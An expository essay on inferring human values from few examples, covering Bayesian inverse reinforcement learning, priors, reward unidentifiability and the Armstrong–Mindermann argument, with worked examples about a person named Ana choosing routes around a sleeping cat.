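# Inferring human values from few examples and the role of prior knowledge

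## What does it mean to learn someone's values from examples?

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine work out what people care about from evidence such as their behaviour, choices or statements. The alternative, having a programmer write a person's values in by hand, often goes wrong. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review that drew on 172 papers, traces many of the failures to stated goals that leave out important nuances, and notes that researchers often worry about machines exploiting the loopholes.

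Learning a person's values from examples is difficult because a machine sees only a small sample of what the person does, and many different sets of values would have produced the same sample. Its conclusions therefore depend partly on the examples and partly on its prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible value systems before it sees any examples from this person. A prior that reflects how human values are related might let a machine learn from fewer examples.

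### Values, preferences and reward functions

McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably throughout the literature. They suggest that values are the most general and abstract of the three, goals are what values become in a particular situation, and preferences rank the options in light of both. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similar definition from earlier work, in which values are "abstract concepts that guide behaviour". Honesty and health are values in this sense. Wanting tea rather than coffee this afternoon is a preference, though it may reflect a value.

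The difference matters because knowing what someone prefers doesn't tell us why they prefer it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a preference is mathematically just an ordering of two options, and that someone who knows only the ordering has little basis for judging new options. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

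Confusing a means with an end when learning someone's values can do serious damage. Marklund and colleagues analyse a toy world with three states, in which an agent has to pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a large but rarely available reward. Suppose the learned reward function credits the intermediate state with even a small fixed share of the value of what it leads to. They prove that if the reward is large and rare enough, the best plan under that function is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible outcome by the person's true standard.

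Asking people directly does not remove the ambiguity. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 free-text answers from 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some respondents meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views.

To calculate with values, researchers usually replace them with a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is to the person. The common form is a weighted sum. A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation, such as the time it takes or the harm it does, and the reward function gives each feature a weight:

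utility of an option = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

A negative weight marks something the person wants to avoid, and the ratio of two weights fixes how much of one thing she would give up for another. ("Utility" here is the total reward that an option brings.)

Critics have objected to this simplification. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a weighted sum puts all values on one scale, whereas people sometimes face two options that are not equally good even though neither is better. They add that no sensor can directly detect whether an act was helpful, because judging helpfulness requires first working out what the other person was trying to do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects to developers' habit of substituting preferences for values. The weighted sum remains in use mainly because a few numbers are enough to evaluate situations that nobody has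 listed in advance.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and inverse reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence about a person's values comes from demonstrations, which are recordings of her behaviour, and comparisons, in which she chooses the better of two options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as choices from a set. The set in a comparison is the two options she is shown, while in a demonstration it is everything she could have done, which she is not shown.

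Suppose a robot has to cross a grid with a rug on it, and its reward function has weights for avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. A person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that misses the rug. From her choice, the learner can infer something about how she values the rug, but nothing about how she values the goal. If she demonstrates the same path instead, the learner can rule out more reward functions, because she also passed over paths that never reach the goal and paths that graze the rug and dirty it. But the learner has to guess which paths she was choosing from, since not taking a path she never noticed is no evidence of what she values.

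Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), take their problem statement from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The task is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment. The learner needs some assumption about the planner, meaning whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour, mistakes included. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person tries to maximise her total reward over time and follows the same rule for choosing actions throughout. Even then, a typical problem has too little information to identify a single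 reward function, so they give every candidate a probability.

### Bayes' rule for values

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(values | examples) ∝ P(values) × P(examples | values)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a set of values given the examples. The right side is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability that someone with those values would have behaved as this person did. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner computes the product for every hypothesis and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are several examples and each choice depends only on the values and the situation, the learner multiplies their likelihoods. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from this rule, nearly twenty years after Ramachandran and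 Amir.

The likelihood needs a model of choice, and the usual one is noisily rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

A person who chooses this way is more likely to choose better options but doesn't always choose the best one. The number β sets how reliably she chooses, from at random when β = 0 to closer and closer to always picking the best option as β grows. With two options, the probability of choosing each depends only on β and the difference in utility. At β = 1, she has a 0.88 probability of choosing an option that is 2 points better than the other. At β = 0.5, that probability falls to 0.73. In a task with many steps, the utility of an action includes everything the person can expect to follow from it.

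Several arguments support this formula. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the description that assumes the least about someone who, on average, gets within a certain distance of the best reward. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites studies in which it predicted human actions well. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) explains that the version for pairs of options, the Bradley-Terry model, is a common basis for training the reward models that steer language models. The formula's weakness is that it treats every mistake as random, while people also make systematic mistakes.

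### Ana, the cat and the picture

Ana has to cross a house. One route takes 4 steps but passes a sleeping cat and would wake it. The other takes 6 steps and passes a picture. A machine observes her take the 6-step route once.

Let each step cost her 1 point, set β = 1, and consider three hypotheses about her values:

- H1: only time matters to her.
- H2: time matters, and waking the cat costs 4 points.
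- H3: time matters, and seeing the picture is worth 4 points.

Under H1, the long route has utility −6 and the short one −4, so Ana would take the long one with probability exp(−6) ÷ (exp(−6) + exp(−4)), or 0.12. Under H2, the cat lowers the short route's utility to −8, while the long route stays at −6. Under H3, the picture raises the long route's utility to −2, while the short route stays at −4. The long route's utility is 2 points higher in both cases, so Ana would take it with probability 0.88 under either hypothesis.

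A flat prior gives each hypothesis a probability of one third. A learner that knows something about people might instead have an informed prior. It might think that being in a hurry is common, that wanting to avoid disturbing sleeping animals is about as common, and that walking further for the sake of a picture in a familiar house is rare. As an illustration, suppose its prior probabilities for the three hypotheses are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Multiplying these by the likelihoods gives about 0.054, 0.440 and 0.044, and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior.

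| Hypothesis | Probability of the long route | Flat prior → posterior | Informed prior → posterior | Probability of the long route with the cat elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, only time | 0.12 | 0.33 → 0.06 | 0.45 → 0.10 | 0.12 |
| H2, time and the cat | 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.82 | 0.12 |
| H3, time and the picture | 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.88 |

The walk counts heavily against H1 under either prior. It doesn't help the learner choose between H2 and H3, because both make the walk equally likely. Under the informed prior, H2 is ten times as probable as H3 both before and after the walk. The learner's relative confidence in cat versus picture therefore comes entirely from its prior, and watching Ana make the same trip a hundred times would not change it.

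This starts to matter once the cat is asleep in another room. H2 then predicts that Ana will take the short route, because nothing offsets the long route's two extra steps. H3 predicts that she will keep taking the long route to visit her picture. Averaging over its posterior, a learner with the flat prior expects the long route with probability 0.48, while a learner with the informed prior expects it with probability 0.18.

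Another example from this changed situation would also be useful. If Ana takes the short route once while the cat is away, the probabilities of the learner with the flat prior move to about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, roughly what the learner with the informed prior had after a single walk.

### What a prior can encode

The informed prior in Ana's case is a tiny structural prior, one that encodes how values are organised. Such a prior can hold several kinds of knowledge:

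- Which features matter: most details of a situation leave most people cold, so a learner can expect most weights to be near zero.
- The signs of the weights and their typical size: people would rather wait less than more, and will usually spend a few steps on a cat's sleep but not a few hours.
- Correlations between weights: someone who walks round a sleeping cat probably also lowers her voice near a sleeping child.
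- Derivation of one value from another: health explains vegetables. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that values have a generative structure, so that a machine can infer some of them from others.
- Similarity between people: how Ana's housemates treat the cat is some evidence about Ana.
- How people err: Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a prior on which mistakes come mostly from limited time and limited capacity for thought.

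In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir tested priors with simple structure. Under one, most situations are likely to carry negligible reward; under another, a few goals are likely to have high reward, with little elsewhere. They also generated adventure games in which an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon, and gave the learner a prior that links the rewards of situations differing in a single detail. For example, whether the door is locked no longer matters once the agent is picking up the treasure chest. The learner recovered the rewards significantly better with this prior than with uninformed ones. The rewards in these games are very different from human values, and Ramachandran and Amir left open whether background knowledge could supply more informative priors.

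Two later papers, *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), note that a prior can include knowledge about the domain, but both assume a uniform prior.

### Learning a task and learning a person

The tie between H2 and H3 is harmless if the machine only ever has to choose a route through this house, with the cat and the picture where they are, because both hypotheses lead to the same route. It matters if the machine is meant to look after Ana's interests in general, because it then has to determine whether she cares about animals.

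Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the two ends of this spectrum in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. In narrow value learning, the machine learns a person's immediate goals, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. In ambitious value learning, it learns her preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. The essay *What is narrow value learning?* instead defines narrow value learning by behaviour. A narrow learner does what people want within some domain, with no guarantee outside it. Narrowness therefore comes in degrees, from a system that has learned what food someone likes to one that helps with her life goals.

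Nearly all practical work, including most IRL, is at the narrow end. Christiano worries that narrow learning will not be enough, because a clever enough machine will make far better plans than humans do, and correcting small errors in what people already do will not be enough to guide it. He also doubts that ambitious learning will always have a unified "what I want" to find, since people often answer simple questions inconsistently. He thinks narrow learning may go further than it seems to, because "stay in control of the AI systems I use" is itself a narrow goal that a machine could learn, and a machine that respects it can keep asking people what they want. The prior matters more towards the ambitious end, because nobody can demonstrate good behaviour in a situation that no human has been in.

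### Why few examples matter

Providing examples takes human effort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that methods built on value surveys do not scale well because they need so much human supervision. McKinlay and colleagues report that people are bad at putting their preferences into explicit statements or numbers and cannot compare enough scenarios to cover every case. *What is narrow value learning?* explains that researchers use IRL partly because they hope that inferring the reward behind a person's actions will take fewer examples than copying the actions.

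A machine that acts while it learns also loses reward because of what it has not yet learned. Suppose that after watching Ana's one walk, the machine starts carrying her tea across the house. The picture is away for cleaning, the cat is back on the 4-step route, and the way round now takes 7 steps. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the behaviour with the smallest expected loss is the one that is best for the average reward function under the posterior. With the flat prior, the average penalty for waking the cat is 0.47 × 4, or about 1.9 points. The short route then loses 5.9 points and the long one loses 7, so the machine walks past the cat. With the informed prior, the penalty is about 3.3 points and the short route loses 7.3, so the machine goes round.

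If H2 is true, the machine with the flat prior has just woken a cat that Ana wanted left asleep. If H3 is true, the machine with the informed prior takes three unnecessary steps on every trip. The flat-prior machine will keep waking the cat on every trip until Ana complains or it sees her use the short route while the cat is away. That one observation would raise its penalty to about 3.1, and it would then take the long route too.

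## Why do examples alone leave a person's values open?

The cat and the picture explain Ana's walk equally well, and not because she made a mistake. Her values would stay open even if she always picked the best option, or if she followed the noisy choice formula with a β that the machine knows. This is because several reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, and most of what she cares about never comes up in her behaviour.

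### Different rewards, same behaviour

The simplest case is a reward function that is zero everywhere. If nothing Ana does gains or loses her anything, whatever she does is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. In every situation, the action the person takes must bring at least as much total reward as any alternative. Each requirement has the form "this weighted sum of rewards is at least zero", so a reward of zero meets them all. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and their rule of thumb for handling it was to choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, but a person's real values may not be the ones with the widest margin.

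Noise in the person's choices also excludes the zero reward. Someone with nothing at stake would take each of Ana's two routes half the time, so a long run of walks by the same route would rule it out. Noise is no help against potential-based shaping, a way of rewriting a reward function that Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Shaping gives each state (each situation the person can be in) a number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward for every move:

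new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(state after the move) − Φ(state before the move)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

Suppose Ana can be in one of two states, the kitchen or the garden, and each minute she either stays where she is or goes to the other. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and her true reward is 1 point for every minute that she starts in the garden. We then assign the kitchen a potential of 0 and the garden a potential of 20.

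| Move | Garden reward (her real values) | Doorway reward (after shaping) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Go out to the garden | 0 | 18 |
| Stay in the garden | 1 | −1 |
| Come back in | 1 | −19 |

Someone with the doorway reward loves stepping outside, slightly dislikes being outside and hates coming back in. Yet from the kitchen, going out and staying out is worth 9 points under both reward functions (0.9 + 0.81 + … under the garden reward and 18 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … under the doorway reward). From the garden, staying there is worth 10 points under the garden reward, while coming in and going straight out again is worth 9.1. Under the doorway reward, the same choices are worth −10 and −10.9, so staying is better by 0.9 points under both reward functions.

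This happens because the potentials cancel along any path. Each move adds the potential of the state it leads to, and the next move subtracts it, so the total changes only by the potential of the starting state. Every plan that starts in the garden loses 20 points under the doorway reward, and plans from the same starting point still differ by the same amounts. The noisy choice formula depends only on these differences, so even a noisy Ana would behave identically under both reward functions, including in the mistakes she makes.

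### What an experimenter could find out

Some ambiguity does no harm. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show that a learner could watch the same agent in several environments and still not know the scale of its rewards. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), because they express the same incentives in different units. The learner also could not rule out a reward of zero in every state, which fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as largely superficial. That seems right for a machine that serves one person, although the units would matter if it had to weigh Ana's points against her housemate's.

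They call the remaining ambiguity experimental because other environments can remove it. In their example, an agent on a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is also rewarding, but less so. Moving the walls settles the question. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, then y is rewarding too, and the learner also finds out roughly how rewarding it is compared with x.

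An experimenter who could choose which actions lead where could learn an agent's rewards from surprisingly few environments. She would first have the agent choose between pairs of states, dropping the losers each time, until only the best state was left. She would find the worst state in the same way. For every other state, she would offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent switches give that state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). She can test all the states at once, so measuring 1,000 states to a precision of 0.01 takes about 27 environments, provided that she sees what the agent would do in every state of every environment.

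Nobody can rearrange a person's life like this, and Amin and Singh call such power unrealistic. So they also simulated a learner that could only move walls on a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average. The learner did much better when it chose further mazes based on which reward functions they would rule out. Their problem was easier than the two-room house, though, because they attach rewards only to states, which rules out anything like the doorway reward from the start.

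### When two environments are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) drop that restriction in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They study an agent whose choices follow a close variant of the noisy choice formula, and assume the learner knows the agent's behaviour perfectly. Their first theorem shows that many reward functions still fit that behaviour. The learner can pick any numbers for how good each state is in the long run, and exactly one reward function will fit both those numbers and the behaviour.

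Examples alone leave a person's values open because a reward function contains more numbers than behaviour can determine. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has n × k numbers. The probabilities of the actions in a state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. The two-room house has four rewards but only two independent probabilities, which leaves one free number, the potential, for each room.

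Their second theorem shows that a learner can recover the reward, up to a constant that changes no choices, if it observes behavior driven by the same reward function under two discount factors or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. In the two-room house, a second discount factor is enough. If Ana became more patient, with γ = 0.99, going out and staying out would be worth 99 points under the garden reward and −81 under the doorway reward, so with the doorway reward she would stay in the kitchen.

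The theorem requires the learner to know both discount factors and to know that the reward function was the same in both cases. If the two cases are two people, the learner has to assume that they have the same values, which is already an assumption about how human values are organised. Cao and colleagues also warn that where the equations are nearly degenerate, small errors in estimating behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

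Asking a different kind of question can replace observing the person in another environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compared what different kinds of evidence leave open, even in unlimited amounts. Demonstrations by a noisily rational person and comparisons between complete paths from the usual starting point both leave shaping open. Comparisons between arbitrary pieces of behaviour, down to single moves, determine the reward of every possible move. For example, if asked whether a minute in the garden is better than nothing, Ana would usually say yes under the garden reward and no under the doorway reward.

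Noisy comparisons are more informative here than perfect ones. If Ana picks the better option 88% of the time and β = 1, the learner can work out that this option is 2 points better. If she never made a mistake, the learner would know only which option she preferred. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

Later work has extended this result without overturning it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general sets of states and actions. In a fixed environment, a person's behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes on events that the behaviour never produces. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies players who respond to one another and shows that observing one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to identify the exact reward. It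 therefore looks for a reward that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour, but finds that a single pair can be too little even for that. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, still lists identification among the basic problems of both fields.

### Using a learned reward somewhere new

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if a machine only has to find the best behaviour in the environment where it learned. The garden and doorway rewards, for example, both send Ana outside. The ambiguity becomes a problem when that environment changes.

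The machine might change how far ahead it plans. If it learned the doorway reward at γ = 0.9 and then planned for Ana at γ = 0.99, it would keep her in the kitchen, away from the one thing she values.

Environments can also differ in what actions lead to. Suppose the garden door is locked, and the machine has stored the doorway reward as a list of actions, with 18 points for "go out". It would try the locked door every minute and count 18 points each time. If it had stored the rewards by where each move starts and ends, a failed attempt would count as staying in the kitchen, for 0 points. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping in this second form preserves the best behaviour in every environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. So whether shaping does damage depends partly on how the learner stores the reward.

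Chance outcomes create a worse problem, which careful record-keeping does not solve. Suppose Ana leaves for the bus at eight and catches it half the time. At best, the learner can infer from her behaviour what leaving at eight is worth to her on average, say 5 points. Catching the bus could be worth 10 and missing it 0, or the other way round. If a new timetable means that she always catches it, the learner cannot tell whether leaving at eight is now worth 10 points or 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the odds in the new environment differ from those in the old one, evidence of this kind leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. Anyone would use prior knowledge about people to dismiss the idea that Ana hopes to miss her bus.

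Economists often need to make predictions like this. Rawat and Rust describe Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so past data provide little evidence of how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax and used those estimates to simulate other tax policies. They found that a lower car tax combined with a higher petrol tax could benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

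To get a single answer from behaviour, economists add an assumption. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, presents the classic one, the anchor action, which fixes the reward of one action in every state in advance. This removes the one free number per state that behaviour leaves undetermined, but a wrong anchor can give wrong values. If the reward for staying put is set at 0 in both of Ana's rooms, the inferred reward is 9 for going out, −9 for coming in, and 0 for being in the garden. This result is unique and fits her behaviour perfectly, but it is wrong about what she values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which offers a simpler way to compute such answers, states that its normalisation selects one reward from a class of rewards that all fit.

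### Values that never come up

All these methods require the person to make choices that bear on the outcome in question. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Another 110 million trips would make the estimates of those trade-offs more precise, but would not show whether the travellers mind having a scorpion in the bedroom.

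In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx observes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it. A machine could be right about every value a person manages to communicate and still have no basis for guessing the rest, a difficulty he calls the value generalization problem. The rest includes many everyday things, and necessarily includes outcomes that have never happened, such as the use of a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe.

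Suppose Ana's reward function includes a feature for a scorpion in the bedroom. In every choice she has ever faced, that feature had the same value for all the options, so it added the same amount to each and canceled out of the choice formula. By Bayes' rule, even a lifetime of observation would therefore leave the learner relying on its prior for the scorpion's weight, as with the cat and the picture. The only exception is a prior that ties this weight to others for which there is evidence, such as how much she minds being hurt.

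Extra environments do not solve this problem as they did the problem of x and y. An experimenter can move a wall to see what people do, but she should not release scorpions and cannot stage a pandemic.

De Font-Reaulx argues that the problem gets worse as machines become more capable, because the more outcomes a system can influence, the more of them it has to evaluate correctly. A system that only picks the next song needs to evaluate only songs. A system with superhuman abilities would have to evaluate even far-fetched catastrophes correctly.

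### Could other people's data fill the gap?

Spotify can predict whether someone will like a band she has never heard because it has data on what else she listens to and on many other listeners. At a 2023 workshop, De Font-Reaulx gave three reasons why this approach would not scale to everything people care about. Many values depend on personal circumstances for which the population offers no reliable precedent. Statistical methods need very large amounts of data. For an outcome that has never occurred, there is no data to generalise from.

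The last two reasons are weaker, though not equally so, for systems trained on very large amounts of text. These systems mostly no longer lack data about people in general, but they still lack it about any particular person, about whom they may have a few messages or nothing at all.

The point about precedents is strongest if the only evidence is what people did when an outcome occurred. But novels, policy arguments and casual talk about asteroids also record what people think of things that have never happened to them. A learner can therefore have evidence about an outcome without observing any behaviour towards it. If the learner describes outcomes by their features, it can also assess an outcome it has never seen that combines familiar features, much as a music service can classify a new song by its sound. So de Font-Reaulx goes too far when he calls a statistical approach "necessarily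 inadequate" here, at least where the new outcome resembles things that people have discussed.

Part of the objection still holds, because some future outcomes may differ from anything anyone has described in exactly the respects that matter. What people say about an imagined outcome can also differ from what they would think of the real one, and de Font-Reaulx defines a person's values by how they would judge an outcome if they encountered it. Even if a million people gave confident opinions about a technology that nobody had used, they could all be wrong about how they would judge it in practice.

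His point about personal circumstances is his strongest. No amount of text by other people can settle whether Ana went the long way for the cat or for the picture. It can make one explanation much more probable, as the informed prior did, and Ana can describe her situation if asked. But a system whose prior reflects only what most people are like will be confidently wrong about her where she differs from them. How much usable knowledge of this kind language models hold is a separate, empirical question.

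### Assumptions or better evidence

More recordings of Ana in the same house would not separate the garden reward from the doorway reward, or show how she feels about scorpions. The learner needs either a different kind of evidence or an assumption about her values.

One way to collect better evidence is to wait until the machine gets something wrong. In *Repeated inverse reinforcement learning* by Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), a machine acts for a person through a series of tasks, and the aim is to surprise her as few times as possible. A surprise is a task where the machine does worse than she would have done. She then demonstrates what she wanted, so her demonstrations cover the tasks where the learned reward fails. This works for cases like Ana's tea, where a surprise means that the cat wakes up, but not for catastrophes, because the machine has to prevent even the first one.

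Assumptions can help a learner choose between reward functions before anything has gone wrong. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because it can arise afresh at every step. Among the reward functions that fit the behaviour, the method looks for the one that changes least often, or one built from as few features as possible. In small grid worlds, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. But these assumptions are about simplicity and could apply to a robot as easily as to a person, so a learner would still need assumptions about people to expect that Ana minds scorpions.

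## Can a person's mistakes be told apart from their values?

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives an example of a systematic mistake that the noisy choice formula leaves out. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. This is the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A learner that treats every mistake as noise cannot tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that attributes the lateness to impatience could conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

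The learner has two unknowns here, what the student values and how she turns her values into actions, and it observes only the actions.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether behaviour alone could settle both unknowns. They describe a person by a planner p and a reward function R. The planner takes in the reward function and returns a policy π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation:

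p(R) = π

A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if the planner, given that reward function, returns the policy she follows. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows her environment and her whole policy. The learner can therefore predict everything she will do and has nothing left to learn by watching her.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return that policy whatever reward function it receives. For example, if Ana always walks around sleeping cats, she may want them to sleep, or she may love waking them but have a planner that always sends her around them. Both hypotheses predict every walk she takes equally well.

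Amin and Singh could remove much of the ambiguity about a rational agent by moving it to new environments. That doesn't work here, because a planner that ignores the reward function can return the right behaviour in every new environment too. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood of Ana's behaviour given her values is a sum over planners:

P(behaviour | values) = the sum over planners of P(behaviour | values, planner) × P(planner)

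The learner cannot calculate this until it has assigned probabilities to the planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this requirement as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

A machine that doesn't know Ana's values can't limit the damage by choosing a cautious plan. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. The regret of a plan is the reward it loses compared with the best plan. Whatever plan the machine chooses, some reward function gives that plan at least half the largest regret possible for any plan under any reward function.

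For example, suppose that under some reward function the available plans score between −10 and 10, and the machine's plan scores 4. Its regret is 6, the difference between the best score and its own. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the same plan scores −4 and the best plan still scores 10, so the regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 whichever plan the machine chooses, so at least one of them is 10 or more. Both reward functions are compatible with Ana's behaviour, so the machine can't exclude the worse case.

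### Why simple explanations don't help

One might expect a sensible prior to rule out a hypothesis as odd as a planner that ignores what its owner wants. Sensible priors do help elsewhere in machine learning. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider a program that is given the correct labels of some items and has to guess the rest. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the known labels carry no information about the others, and no method beats random guessing. Even after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a prior favouring simple labellings allows a method to do better than chance. The guaranteed advantage may be small, but they also describe a method that does well on structured problems if its examples are varied enough.

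Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. In a prior based on this measure, each extra bit of program length roughly halves a hypothesis's probability. They apply the measure to combinations of a planner and a reward function, and find that some of the simplest combinations are absurd.

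| Planner and reward function | What they imply about Ana | What a machine maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | She values nothing and would act the same way whatever she valued | Anything |
| Greedy planner, 1 point for whatever she does and 0 for anything else | She values each of her actions for its own sake and never makes a mistake | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
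| Anti-greedy planner, −1 point for whatever she does and 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option | Stop her from doing anything she would have done |
| Reversed planner −p, reversed reward −R | She wants the opposite of what she really wants and plans backwards | Bring about what she most wants to avoid |

The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the anti-greedy planner picks the one with the lowest. The reversed planner −p treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so given −R it returns Ana's policy, just as p does given R.

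Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three combinations degenerate. Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible combination can be much simpler than the policy itself. Turning the policy into a degenerate combination takes only a few more lines of code, such as "return this policy" or "give 1 point for the action this policy picks". The degenerate combinations are therefore at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the simplest compatible one. The reversed combination is about as complex as the original because changing two signs takes very little code.

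Armstrong and Mindermann prove these two results for "reasonable" programming languages, in which short programs can perform a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the action with the largest reward. They leave it to intuition how short those programs must be. They need this condition because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for Ana's real planner and values while everything else takes pages.

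They only conjecture that Ana's real planner and values are more complex than the degenerate combinations. They argue that a true account of her would have to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An adequate account would have to state how strong this effect is in each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that people disagree about what is rational, so any particular account contains information that isn't in the behaviour. Thousands of years of thought about rationality have not produced a simple recipe, which they consider suggestive but not a proof.

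If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior favours the absurd explanations. If the real planner and reward function took 100 more bits to describe than an absurd pair, they would start out about 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity gives the learner little reason to prefer Ana's values to their opposite, because a planner that minimises total reward is no harder to program than one that maximises it.

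Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains when simplicity accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate combinations, but they expect it to allow others that divide the complexity differently.

This argument could also apply to physics. The history of the universe could come from the familiar laws and some starting conditions, or from a law that produces the same history whatever the starting conditions. A physicist can tolerate this ambiguity because both accounts predict the same observations. It matters for Ana because the machine acts on the reward function alone, and two accounts that predict the same behaviour can lead it to take opposite actions.

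### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it cannot derive from observation. Examples are "people are usually trying to get what they want" and "nobody wants to miss a deadline for its own sake". People constantly judge one another's behaviour as irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions.

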